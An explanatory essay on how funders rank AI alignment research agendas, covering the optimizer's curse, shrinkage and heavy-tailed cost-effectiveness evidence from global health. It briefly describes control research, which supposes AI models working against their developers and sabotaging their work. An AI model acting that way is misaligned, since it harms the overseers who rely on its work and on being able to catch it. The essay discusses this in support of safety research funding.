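# Heavy tails and the optimizer's curse in ranking alignment research agendas

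## What funders of alignment research are trying to rank

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it depends on grants from philanthropists and governments, who receive far more proposals than they can fund, so they must judge which lines of research do the most good for the money. The lines of research may differ enormously in value, but nobody can measure that value directly, so funders rely on estimates that may be wrong by large multiples. When funders pick the highest of many such estimates, they tend to pick an overestimate, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

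### Research agendas

In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes the task of alignment research as building AI that follows human intent, has no harmful side effects and stays under human control. It adds that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Researchers disagree about which methods will keep working, and the field has split into many lines of research.

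An alignment research agenda is a line of work that several people or groups pursue toward this aim. The broadest public survey of these agendas is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of an annual review by Arb Research. It lists more than seventy agendas and acknowledges that the category is loose. Work may be grouped into an agenda because it uses similar methods, because it has similar aims, or just because the people doing it work together, and one paper may belong to several agendas.

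The largest is iterative alignment, which adjusts a model's behaviour by training it on its own outputs. Most AI companies have teams for this, and the review puts the total at over 500 full-time staff. Reverse engineering, with an estimated 100 to 200 people, takes a trained neural network apart to find out what computation each piece performs. Control research, with an estimated 5 to 50 people, assumes that a model may already be working against its developers and looks for procedures that get useful work out of it while catching sabotage. The review's entry on *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones, gives an estimate of 2 to 20 people. The learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of what it means for two agents to be aligned, has three people.

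These numbers are rough. The authors spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and stopped at the end of November 2025, before the largest increases in funding. A reader from AE Studio, which the review covers, pointed out that three titles under the company's entry matched no real paper or post. The estimated head count for control spans a factor of ten, and the value of the work is much harder to estimate than the number of people doing it.

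### The funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest funder of alignment research. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, doubled that amount in 2025, and expects to multiply it again in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. That is about two and a half times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 Main Round.

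The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for wealthy donors. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor until 2026, when Moskovitz joined and took on $29 million of the $63 million budget, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a grantmaking platform. Moskovitz's fortune therefore now funds a large part of both budgets.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and foundations, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its first round drew more than 800 applications and funded 60. The Institute had planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but now says on the project's page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

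The table gives Coefficient Giving's own sums, the Institute's for its project, and Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026 for everyone else.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, given or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | up to $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
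| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34M | $63M |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet launched | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| UK Alignment Project | launched in July | £27M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |

The rows overlap because some funders give through others, and several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses. The OpenAI Foundation figure is Manifund's estimate of the AI safety share of a much wider pledge. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), the foundation promised at least $1 billion over a year for health, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes. Much of the money in the table pays for policy work, training and security rather than alignment research.

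Funders usually support organisations and projects rather than agendas directly, but their decisions depend partly on how they judge the agendas. When Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that helped to found control research, they were betting partly on the people and partly on control. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, to save money for its most important bets, so it is in effect ranking its options even if nobody writes down numbers.

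### The value of an extra dollar

Funders are trying to rank agendas by how much good one more dollar would do, which can differ a lot from how much good each agenda does in total. Iterative alignment may well be the most useful work in the field, but companies already pay hundreds of people to do it, so a philanthropist's dollar may change little. The next dollar could do more good in a three-person agenda, even if that agenda is less important overall.

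For an agenda, this value is a product of several factors divided by a cost:

value of an extra dollar = (M × S × U × H) / C

M is the chance that the danger the agenda addresses would arise. S is the chance that the research succeeds, U is the chance that someone uses the result, H is the harm that its use would avoid, and C is the cost. For control research, M would be the chance that powerful models try to subvert their developers, S the chance that researchers find procedures that stop them, and U the chance that AI companies adopt those procedures in time. Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so U is the chance of adoption if the problem is real and the research has worked. Because funders are deciding where to give extra money, S has to be the *increase* in the chance of success that the money buys, so an agenda that would succeed anyway scores close to zero.

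H can be measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a unit from health economics. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or death. Suppose a hypothetical agenda receives a $10 million grant. The chance that the problem matters is 25%, the grant raises the chance of success by one percentage point, the chance that a successful result is used is 40%, and success would avert a billion DALYs, about as many as twenty million deaths at fifty lost years each. The grant would then avert an expected 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000,000 = 1 million DALYs, or 0.1 DALYs per dollar.

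A second evaluator might double each of the four factors in the numerator, using 50% instead of 25%, two percentage points instead of one, 80% instead of 40%, and two billion DALYs instead of one billion. No single change looks outlandish, but together they raise the estimate sixteenfold, to 1.6 DALYs per dollar. A third evaluator who halves every factor gets about 0.006. The second estimate is 256 times the third, though both evaluators stayed within a factor of two of the first on every input.

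If the errors in the four factors are independent, they partly cancel, because usually some estimates are too high and others too low. When each factor is typically off by a multiple of 2, the product is typically off by a multiple of about 4. When each is off by a multiple of 3, the product is off by about 9. The errors don't cancel this way when they share a cause, as they would if an evaluator who likes an agenda rates it too generously on every factor. If all four estimates are 3 times too high, the product is 81 times too high.

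The formula also leaves out the possibility that research does harm. Chances are never negative, so if H is positive, the lowest possible result is zero. Some people think certain research is harmful. One commenter on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* argued that control work raises the risk of catastrophe because it makes early warning incidents less likely. A funder who takes that seriously has to subtract a second product for the harm, and the result may be negative.

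### Scales, tails and beliefs

The *true value* of an agenda is the good we would expect an extra dollar of funding to do if we knew everything knowable. Nobody observes it, so funders have to use an evaluator's *estimate*, which equals the true value times an error.

Because the errors multiply, they are easier to follow on a *logarithmic scale*, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100, and multiplying two numbers means adding their distances from 1. The scale can't show zero or negative values, so it leaves out research that has no value or does harm.

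The *error factor* is the typical multiple by which an estimate is off. With an error factor of 10, about two thirds of estimates lie between a tenth of the true value and ten times it. The rest are split evenly above and below that range, so roughly one estimate in six is more than ten times the true value. If the invented agenda really averts 0.1 DALYs per dollar, about one evaluator in six would report more than 1 DALY per dollar.

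A distribution has a *heavy tail* when a few extreme cases hold a large share of the total. Wealth is distributed this way, but human height isn't, since nobody is ten times as tall as the median person. Two kinds of heavy-tailed distribution matter here, and they differ in how fast the extreme cases thin out.

In a *log-normal distribution*, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. This distribution arises when many independent factors multiply, so it is a natural first guess both for the true values of agendas and for the errors in estimates. If a log-normal distribution has a median of 1 and about two thirds of cases lie between 0.1 and 10, then about 16% of cases exceed 10, 2.3% exceed 100 and 0.13% exceed 1,000. The average is about 14. If the values of agendas were distributed this way, a funder who missed the top 1% of agendas would miss roughly half of the total value.

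In a *power law*, or Pareto distribution, the share of cases above a value x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is called the *tail index*. With a tail index of 1, each tenfold increase in x leaves a tenth as many cases above it, and with an index of 2, a hundredth as many. A lower index therefore means a heavier tail. (Some authors instead quote the exponent of the density curve, which is higher by one.) In a power law, the share falls by the same factor at every tenfold step, but in the log-normal example the factor grows, from 7 between 10 and 100 to 17 between 100 and 1,000 and more than 40 between 1,000 and 10,000. This difference is hardly visible among ordinary cases, but it determines how believable a claim of a thousandfold advantage is.

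A funder's *prior* is what it believes about an option's value before taking an estimate of that value into account, and its *posterior* is what it believes afterwards. Suppose a funder expects a typical agenda to avert 0.01 DALYs per dollar, and an evaluator estimates 1 for a new agenda. Because the funder knows that evaluators make large errors, it settles on a posterior of 0.1, halfway between the prior and the estimate on a logarithmic scale. Moving an estimate toward the prior is called *shrinkage*, and the noisier the estimate, the further it should move.

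### Why global health is the comparison

To know how far to move, an evaluator needs to know how wrong such estimates tend to be, and the only way to find out is to compare old estimates with later evidence. There is little to compare in alignment, because few evaluators have published figures for the value of an agenda and the harm in question mostly concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. Lightcone Commons, the funding platform in the table above, tells prospective donors that there are "very few reliable proxies" for telling good grants from bad ones.

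Global health is a better place to look. Researchers there have published cost-effectiveness estimates for many programmes, in DALYs or similar units, and others have since checked some of them. The two fields also share a major donor, Coefficient Giving. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that specialises in such estimates, says Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million in 2026 for programmes GiveWell recommends.

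The estimates are also built alike, as a chain of factors. In global health, these are how many people a programme reaches, how many of them would have fallen ill, how well the treatment works, and what it costs. These factors are easier to estimate than those in alignment. Malaria certainly exists, so M is 1. Trials can measure how well a bed net works, and surveys can count how many people sleep under one. An alignment evaluator has to guess at the equivalent of each, so the errors in alignment estimates are probably larger than those found in global health.

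## Why the option with the highest estimate usually disappoints

A funder who chooses the agendas with the highest estimates will usually find them worse than estimated. An agenda reaches the top of a list partly because it is good and partly because its evaluator's errors went in its favour, so overestimates are more common at the top. Over many grants, these errors don't cancel as they roughly would if the funder chose agendas at random, so large errors do more damage. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and calculated how large it can be.

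### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler begin with a decision maker choosing among three options, all with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each one separately. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between −1 and 1. Each estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that if the analyst repeated the study many times, the estimates of any one option would average to its true value.

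The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is below zero only if all three are, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. So seven times out of eight, the decision maker expects a gain from an option whose true value is zero. The highest estimate averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero, and because every option's true value is zero, this is also the average disappointment.

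The same result holds on a logarithmic scale if evaluators are as likely to overestimate by a given factor as to underestimate by it. Suppose three agendas would each avert 0.1 DALYs per dollar, and estimates have an error factor of 10, meaning that one standard deviation is a tenfold difference. The highest estimate is then typically 10^0.85, or about 7, times too high. The top-ranked agenda seems to avert about 0.7 DALYs per dollar, even though no evaluator was biased in its favour.

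More options mean more chances of a large error. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) explains that the highest of several independent estimates lies below a given level only if all of them do, so with n options the probability is that for one estimate raised to the power of n. A single estimate has an 84% chance of being less than one standard deviation too high. The chance that all the estimates are within that limit is 60% with three options, 18% with ten and practically zero with a hundred.

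The table shows the average disappointment when all options have equal value. Smith and Winkler calculated the averages for up to ten options. For 30 options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook's figure of about two standard deviations. The figure for 100 options comes from Ben-Haim's rule.

| Options | Average excess of the highest estimate, in standard deviations | Typical multiple, error factor 3 | Typical multiple, error factor 10 |
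|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 | 35 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 9.4 | 110 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 16 | 320 |

Going from 10 options to 100 adds only about one standard deviation to the expected overestimate, but if one standard deviation is a factor of 10, the overestimate becomes ten times larger. The count should also include options that somebody dismissed after a brief look. The blogger titotal (2026) makes this point about lists of threats to human survival in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, arguing that a threat somebody dropped would have been on the list if a rough calculation had gone the other way.

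Funding many winners instead of one only partly reduces the overestimate. If the UK Alignment Project's 800 or so applications had all been equally good, and reviewers had ranked them on estimates with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would have been about 3.2 standard deviations too high, and the top 60 would still have been 1.9 standard deviations too high on average.

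### Why unbiased estimates give a biased winner

The effect persists even when applications differ in quality, as real ones do, and when errors don't follow a bell curve. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that assumes only that the estimates are unbiased, and so does *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on the statistics of choosing between models.

Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. They may or may not be the same option. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, or it wouldn't have won. The winner's true value is at most as high as the best option's true value. Subtracting true values from estimates gives

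winner's estimate − winner's true value ≥ best option's estimate − best option's true value

The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of the best option. Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so this error averages zero. The winner's error is never smaller, so it averages zero or more. The average is zero only if the best option always has the highest estimate. Otherwise, the winner's estimate is too high on average.

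An unbiased estimate has errors that average to zero for an option chosen in advance. The option with the highest estimate can't be identified in advance, because the errors help determine which option it is.

Smith and Winkler found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, as it should if wrong picks drive it. They gave three options true values of −1, 0 and 1, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. This figure comes from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced the 0.22 they first reported. With gaps of 2 between the true values instead of 1, the chance of a correct pick rises to 92% and the disappointment falls to 0.21.

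For agendas with an error factor of 10, a gap of 1 means each agenda is ten times as valuable as the next. Even then, the funder fails to pick the best one more than a quarter of the time, and the winner's estimate is typically 3.5 times its true value. If each agenda is a hundred times as valuable as the next, the winner's estimate is typically only about 1.6 times its true value. The severity of the curse therefore depends on the spread of true values relative to the size of the errors.

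### Earlier versions and the winner's curse

Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) describes two accounts of the problem that predate Smith and Winkler's. Keith Brown pointed out in 1974 that when a company selects a few investment projects from many, its revenues will tend to fall short of its projections, even if the projections are unbiased across all the projects it considered. In 1984 Harrison and March studied the same pattern under the name "postdecision surprise". Thaler illustrates it with a university department hiring a new professor. Interviewing more candidates can be worthwhile because it leads to a better hire, even though that person is more likely to fall short of the department's expectations.

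The statistician Andrew Gelman also found the bias independently, in a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. Gelman (2026) recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that they were trying to estimate the total value of a series of decisions. That total comes out too high if an analyst assumes that the option that looks better at each step will be worth as much as estimated.

The *winner's curse* is the corresponding problem in auctions. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a piece of land that is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own expert's estimate. The company with the most optimistic expert tends to win. It may pay more than the land is worth or make a smaller profit than it expected.

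The winner's curse arises in auctions, where many bidders estimate the value of one thing and the highest bid wins. The optimizer's curse can arise without rivals or prices, when one decision maker estimates the values of many options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Alignment funders can run into both. If ten funders assess the same proposal and only the most enthusiastic one pays for it, that funder's estimate is probably too high, even if the funder considered no other proposal.

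A winning bidder can overpay even when bidders underestimate an item's value on average. Thaler reports an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid across 48 auctions was $10.01.

### When the order is wrong too

The optimizer's curse can harm a funder by inflating what it expects from a grant, or by leading it to make the wrong grant. Gelman stresses that the estimate can be too optimistic even when the decision is sound. Inflated expectations still matter when a funder decides how much to spend now and how much to save, or how to divide its money between alignment and malaria, but they don't by themselves change which agenda ranks first.

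If all the estimates are equally noisy and the funder had no earlier reason to prefer one agenda, the agenda with the highest estimate is still the best pick. Suppose agenda A has an estimate of 10 and agenda B has an estimate of 8, and the errors in both follow the same bell curve. The true values are 9 and 5, but the funder doesn't know which value belongs to which agenda. If A is worth 9 and B is worth 5, the estimates are too high by 1 and 3. If A is worth 5 and B is worth 9, A's estimate is too high by 5 and B's is too low by 1.

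With bell-shaped errors, a pair of errors becomes less likely as the sum of their squares grows. That sum is 1 + 9 = 10 if A is the better agenda and 25 + 1 = 26 if B is, so A is probably better. The same holds for any two unequal true values. The funder should lower both estimates, but by the same rule, so A stays ahead. MaxReith, a commenter on titotal's post about existential risk, concluded that when estimates are equally noisy, nobody can improve on picking the highest one, even if it is far too high.

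This argument assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. If evaluators are occasionally wrong by a huge factor, a very high estimate may be the result of such an error, and an option with a more modest estimate may be the better choice.

The order can also change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first is marked 50, and that number is exact. The other nine are marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but these numbers may be off by as many as 19 coins in either direction. The box marked 60 looks best, and four others also appear to beat the first box, but all nine contain 45 coins, so the first box is the best choice.

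titotal simulated this problem for charities in February 2026, before turning to existential risk. The first version had 30 programmes whose true values followed a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Every programme's estimate had an error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the highest estimate typically exceeded the programme's true value by about 50 lives, or around 25%. The programme with the highest estimate was actually the best slightly more than half the time, and otherwise it was usually among the top three.

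In the second version, titotal made half of the programmes "speculative", with errors four times as large as those of the other, "grounded" programmes. The true values of both groups came from the same bell curve. A speculative programme ranked first 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programmes and picking the highest-rated grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives.

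In this set-up, the highest-rated of the 15 speculative programmes has an average estimate of about 390 lives but an average true value of about 80. For the highest-rated grounded programme, the averages are about 190 and 155. The speculative programme's estimate is about twice as high even though its true value is about half as large, because most of its estimate is error.

The simulation's result depends on giving both groups the same spread of true values, as titotal points out, so it doesn't show that funders should always avoid speculative work. If the true values of speculative programmes were also four times as widely spread, their estimates would be as reliable, relative to that spread, as the grounded ones, and the speculative winner would usually deserve its top ranking. A funder choosing between a well-understood alignment agenda and a speculative one therefore needs to know whether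 speculative agendas vary more in true value, and by enough to make up for their larger errors. If they don't, the funder has to discount the speculative estimates more heavily before ranking them, which Bayesian shrinkage does.

### Errors that agendas share

The calculations so far assume that the errors in the estimates are independent. Smith and Winkler expect errors in practice to be positively correlated, because the estimates often share inputs. For example, several strategies for developing a new technology may depend on the same guess about whether the technology will work.

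The effect appears even with two options of equal value, when an analyst is equally likely to rate each one too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker then picks an overrated option. If the errors always go the same way, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen option's estimate is correct on average.

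In alignment, a shared ingredient might be the number of lives at stake. If every evaluator uses a figure that is five times too high, every agenda's estimate is too high by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The error does distort a comparison between alignment and malaria, because the malaria estimates don't use that figure.

Partial correlation between the errors weakens the curse gradually. If the options have equal true values and every pair of bell-shaped errors has correlation ρ, the disappointment is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. A correlation of 0.75 halves it. With ten agendas and an error factor of 10, the winner's estimate would then typically be about 6 times too high instead of 35. But correlation can't make the winner's estimate too low on average. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) notes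 that the highest of several quantities that each average zero can't average less than zero.

In titotal's analysis, the optimizer's curse was worse when true values were correlated and milder when errors were correlated. Agendas that resemble each other may have similar true values, so a smaller error can reverse their order. When both correlations occur, titotal expects the curse to be milder overall.

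### Funders who assess only one agenda

A funder might reply that it has never ranked agendas, because it looked at only one, estimated its value and decided to support it. titotal partly accepts the same reply from people who have estimated only one existential risk, since the curse wouldn't affect an estimate of something picked at random.

A funder usually hears of an agenda because an adviser, a colleague or a researcher thought it more promising than others. That selection favours agendas whose promise was overestimated. The funder may then start from that person's estimate, or may make the same mistakes because they share the same beliefs.

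The more independent the funder's assessment is, the more of the overestimate it removes. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that a second estimate of the winner is unbiased if its error is independent of the errors in the first round, because the second estimate played no part in choosing the winner. A funder who reads the same papers and talks to the same researchers as the person who recommended the agenda will probably repeat some of the original errors.

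People disagree about how independent such judgements are in AI safety. titotal suspects that a small, close-knit community passed on early overestimates of AI risk. Jack_S, a commenter, replied that many people had identified the danger independently, often before anyone ranked or quantified it, and judged the arguments on their merits. That reply applies better to the general claim that AI is dangerous than to the value of a particular agenda, which far fewer people have tried to estimate.

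Even an independent assessment doesn't help if the funder uses it to make another selection. Suppose a funder assesses one new agenda each month and supports it only if the estimate clears a fixed bar. The funder never compares two agendas, but it is still selecting on estimates, like the company in Brown's example. If all the agendas are equally good and the bar is one standard deviation above their true value, about one in six will clear it. The estimates for those agendas will be 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. With an error factor of 10, they will typically be more than thirty times too high.

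## How unequal the true values may be

How much errors distort a ranking depends partly on how far apart the true values are. Nobody has measured the true values of alignment agendas, but researchers in global health and social policy have estimated the cost-effectiveness of hundreds of programmes. In most of their lists, a few programmes look far better than the rest, though some of that gap comes from errors in the estimates.

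### Health programmes in poor countries

The best-known evidence comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013). The paper uses figures from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 reference work that estimates how many DALYs health programmes avert per dollar.

Ord first compares five ways of fighting HIV and AIDS, using DCP2's estimates of how much good each does per dollar. The least effective is surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that AIDS patients develop. Antiretroviral drugs do about 50 times as much good as the surgery, and preventing transmission from mother to child does five times as much as the drugs. Condom distribution is about twice as effective as preventing mother-to-child transmission, and educating high-risk groups such as sex workers is twice as effective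 as condom distribution. By the unrounded estimates, education is 1,400 times as effective as the surgery.

Across all 108 programmes, the estimates run from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best programme is therefore 15,000 times as effective as the worst and 60 times as effective as the median, though people often quote these ratios as 10,000 and 50. If a funder gave every programme the same amount, the top fifth would produce about 80% of the benefit.

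Ord warns that the true values may vary less than the estimates. Even if the best programmes are only a tenth as good as they look and the worst are ten times better than they look, the best are still 150 times as good as the worst. But if the top estimate is ten times too high and the median is right, the best programme is only six times as good as the median. DCP2 did contain errors of that size.

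### Comparing the best with the average

Other fields show a similar pattern. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, collected all the comparable lists it could find in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* The table shows how many times better the top 2.5% of options in each list appear to be than the median and the mean.

| Field | Options compared | Top 2.5% against the median | Top 2.5% against the mean |
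|---|---|---|---|
| Health in poorer countries (DCP2) | 107 | 52 | 11 |
| Health in poorer countries (third edition, DCP3) | 93 | 38 | 10 |
| Public health in the UK | about 200 | 120 | 15 |
| US social policy, leaving out harmful policies | about 300 | 68 | 16 |
| Schooling in poorer countries | 41 | 220 | 20 |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | about 20 | 18 | 8 |

The top 2.5% of a list this short is only a few options, and for schooling and climate it is in effect just the best one. One lucky estimate can therefore change these ratios a lot.

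For a funder who would otherwise pick at random, the mean is the fair comparison because it is the expected value of a random pick, which is usually mediocre but sometimes one of the best. In DCP2 the mean is 23 DALYs per $1,000 and the median is 5, so switching from a random programme to the top 2.5% raises the expected benefit about elevenfold, although the top 2.5% are about fifty times better than the median. Comparisons with the worst option are even less useful, because its value may be close to zero, which makes the ratio arbitrarily large. A funder who can rule out the worse half by common sense already expects about twice the mean, so the gain falls to five- or sixfold.

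Arithmetic also limits the gain. If no option does harm, the top 2.5% can hold at most all of the value, so they can average at most 40 times the mean. Likewise, the best of seventy alignment agendas can't be worth more than seventy times their average, even if the other sixty-nine are worthless. The best agenda could still be worth a million times the median, because this limit applies only to comparisons with the average.

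Differences tend to be smaller within narrower fields. Among US criminal justice programmes, the top 2.5% average about 3 times the mean. The best of 19 tactics for getting Americans to vote yields 2.7 times as many votes per dollar as the average tactic. Alignment agendas all belong to one field and share an aim, so their values may be closer together than those in DCP2, which covers interventions as different as cancer surgery and condoms. But agendas such as a mathematical theory of agents and a system for catching sabotage have much less in common than voting tactics such as leaflets and phone calls.

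### How much of the difference is error

Errors make estimates more unequal than the true values. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the variance of the estimates on a logarithmic scale is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors.

In DCP2, one standard deviation of the estimates is a factor of about 9, which we can call their *spread factor*. If the estimates have an error factor of 3, the spread factor of the true values is about 7. It falls to 4.5 with an error factor of 5, and to about 2 with an error factor of 8. With an error factor of 9, the programmes could all be equally good.

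The published figures don't show which case applies. In *Ranking 93 health interventions for low- and middle-income countries by cost-effectiveness*, Horton, Gelband and colleagues (2017) drew DCP3's estimates from 149 studies and, where they had a range for a programme, ranked it by the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. In *A one stop shop for cost-effectiveness evidence?*, Arnold, Griffin and colleagues (2019) used DCP3 to help plan which treatments a health system should pay for, and called for future editions to quantify the uncertainty.

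A list of education programmes in the UK provides weak evidence that estimation error makes programmes look more unequal than they are. The top 2.5% are only 2.2 times as good as the mean. 80,000 Hours suggests this may be partly because most of the figures combine several studies, which removes some of the noise. But the list is also short and covers a narrower range of programmes, which could explain the small gap too.

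Other problems can make the true differences smaller or larger than the estimated ones. The best programmes in a list may no longer need money. Vaccinating children was among the most cost-effective options, but the Gates Foundation and aid agencies already pay for most of it. On the other hand, each estimate usually covers a programme in general, while its value depends on where it runs. Bed nets do far more good in Burkina Faso than in India, where malaria kills people at about a fiftieth of the rate. The lists also leave out most options that are hard to test, such as lobbying and research, which may include some of the best.

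Weighing all this, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable options in a field are really 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, compared with the 8 to 20 times in the data, and it thinks the lower end more likely. In a log-normal distribution, the measured ratios correspond to spread factors of about 3 to 7, and the corrected ones to about 1.7 to 3.6. (DCP2's spread factor of 9 is higher because its very worst programmes stretch the logarithmic scale while hardly affecting the mean.)

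For options that nobody can measure in advance, 80,000 Hours would widen the differences by another factor of 2 to 10, so that the best might be as much as 100 times the mean. This range is the most relevant to alignment research but has the least evidence, since it rests on the organisation's impression of other people's estimates, which themselves contain errors. If no option does harm, the best can be 100 times the mean only when there are at least a hundred options, so seventy agendas could not reach that ratio unless some of them did harm.

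### Power law or log-normal

Values can be very unequal even if the largest are less extreme than a power law would imply. Dickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, compared several distributions with the 93 estimates in DCP3. A power law with a tail index of 1.11 fits them well, and a bell curve hardly fits at all. But a log-normal distribution fits at least as well as the power law, and 93 programmes include too few extreme cases to tell the two apart. Joshua Blake, a commenter, objected that this undercuts the article's title, since the choice between the two distributions can matter a great deal when searching for the very best option.

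Dickens also simulated how errors affect the fit by drawing true values from a power law, multiplying them by random errors and fitting a new power law to the results. The errors made the tail look heavier than it was. If the errors in DCP3 have a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural log units (a factor of about 1.6), the true tail index is about 1.15. If the standard deviation is 1 (a factor of 2.7), the true index is about 1.8.

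These distributions are very different. In an exact power law with an index of 1.15, the top 1% of options hold about 55% of the total value. With an index of 1.8, they hold 13%. An error factor of 2.7 is not large, since the product of four independent guesses, each typically off by a factor of 2, is typically off by a factor of 4.

The overall inequality is less sensitive to error. DCP3's estimates have a spread factor of 5.4, and removing errors with a spread factor of 2.7 lowers it only to 3.9. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that programmes differ severalfold than they are for any particular claim about the extremes.

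An earlier forum post, *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance*, fitted power laws to the top 20 or 30 options in three fields and found tail indices of 1.02 for health, 0.6 for education and 1.8 for climate policy. A commenter warned that fitting a straight line to points on a logarithmic chart, as the post did, is not a valid way to estimate the index. The education index would imply an infinite average, which no real set of programmes can have.

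### The evidence from effect sizes

Other data seem to show no heavy tail. The economist Eva Vivalt presented results from AidGrade, an organisation that collects trials of development programmes, in which programme effects roughly follow a bell curve. The economist Robin Hanson took this as evidence against the claim that a few programmes are vastly better than the rest. Kaufman's *Effectiveness* (2015) replied that the two sides were measuring different things.

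AidGrade's figures are *effect sizes*, which measure how far a programme shifts an outcome relative to how much that outcome normally varies between people. Effect sizes leave out cost. Two programmes that each raise test scores by 0.2 standard deviations have the same effect size, but if one costs $2 per child and the other $200, their cost-effectiveness differs a hundredfold. Effect sizes also leave out how much the outcome matters. As 80,000 Hours points out, curing a fifth of patients counts the same whether they have cancer or a cold.

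Kaufman adds that the trials may distort even the picture of effect sizes. Researchers tend to avoid studying small effects because detecting them takes large, expensive trials. AidGrade also averages programmes of very different sizes, so a trial that pays families $10 to send a child to school may be combined with one that pays $100. And even if every factor in cost-effectiveness followed a bell curve, multiplying many of them could still produce a roughly log-normal distribution.

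The reply shows that bell-shaped effects are compatible with very unequal cost-effectiveness. In DCP2, dividing benefits by costs widens the differences. But if much of the inequality in global health comes from costs and from how serious the diseases are, less of it may carry over to alignment. Most agendas' money goes to similar researchers and computers, and many agendas aim to prevent the same catastrophe, so C and H in the formula for the value of an extra dollar may vary less than in health. Large differences would then have to come mainly from the chances that a danger is real, that more money solves it and that someone uses the solution.

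The first and last of these chances can't exceed 100%. If a typical agenda has a 25% chance of addressing a real danger, no agenda can have more than 4 times that chance, although a bad one can fall below it by any factor. The middle factor can exceed its typical value by much more, because a grant usually raises the chance of success by very little. One grant might raise it by a hundredth of a percentage point and another of the same size by a whole point. An exceptionally valuable agenda is therefore most likely one where a little money makes an unusually large difference to the research's chance of success.

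### Returns on research and innovation

Funds that pay for new ideas are a closer comparison for alignment research than lists of health programmes are, because a health programme that worked once will probably work again, whereas researchers make a discovery only once.

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) began in 2010 as a fund within USAID, the US government's aid agency. According to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration's cuts eliminated it in 2025, and it returned in February 2026 as an independent nonprofit with $48 million from two private donors. In its early years, DIV gave up to $100,000 for pilots, up to $1 million for tests, and up to $15 million to expand projects that had already shown results.

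The economist Michael Kremer, who co-founded DIV, and several colleagues traced its first 41 projects, some of which Kremer had helped develop. According to Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, five of them had produced $281 million in net benefits by 2019, while the whole portfolio had cost $16 million. The fund therefore produced at least $17 in net benefits for every dollar spent, even if the other 36 projects achieved nothing. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* names the five: cheap reading glasses, road safety stickers, dispensers for treating drinking water, a digital attendance system, and software for community health workers.

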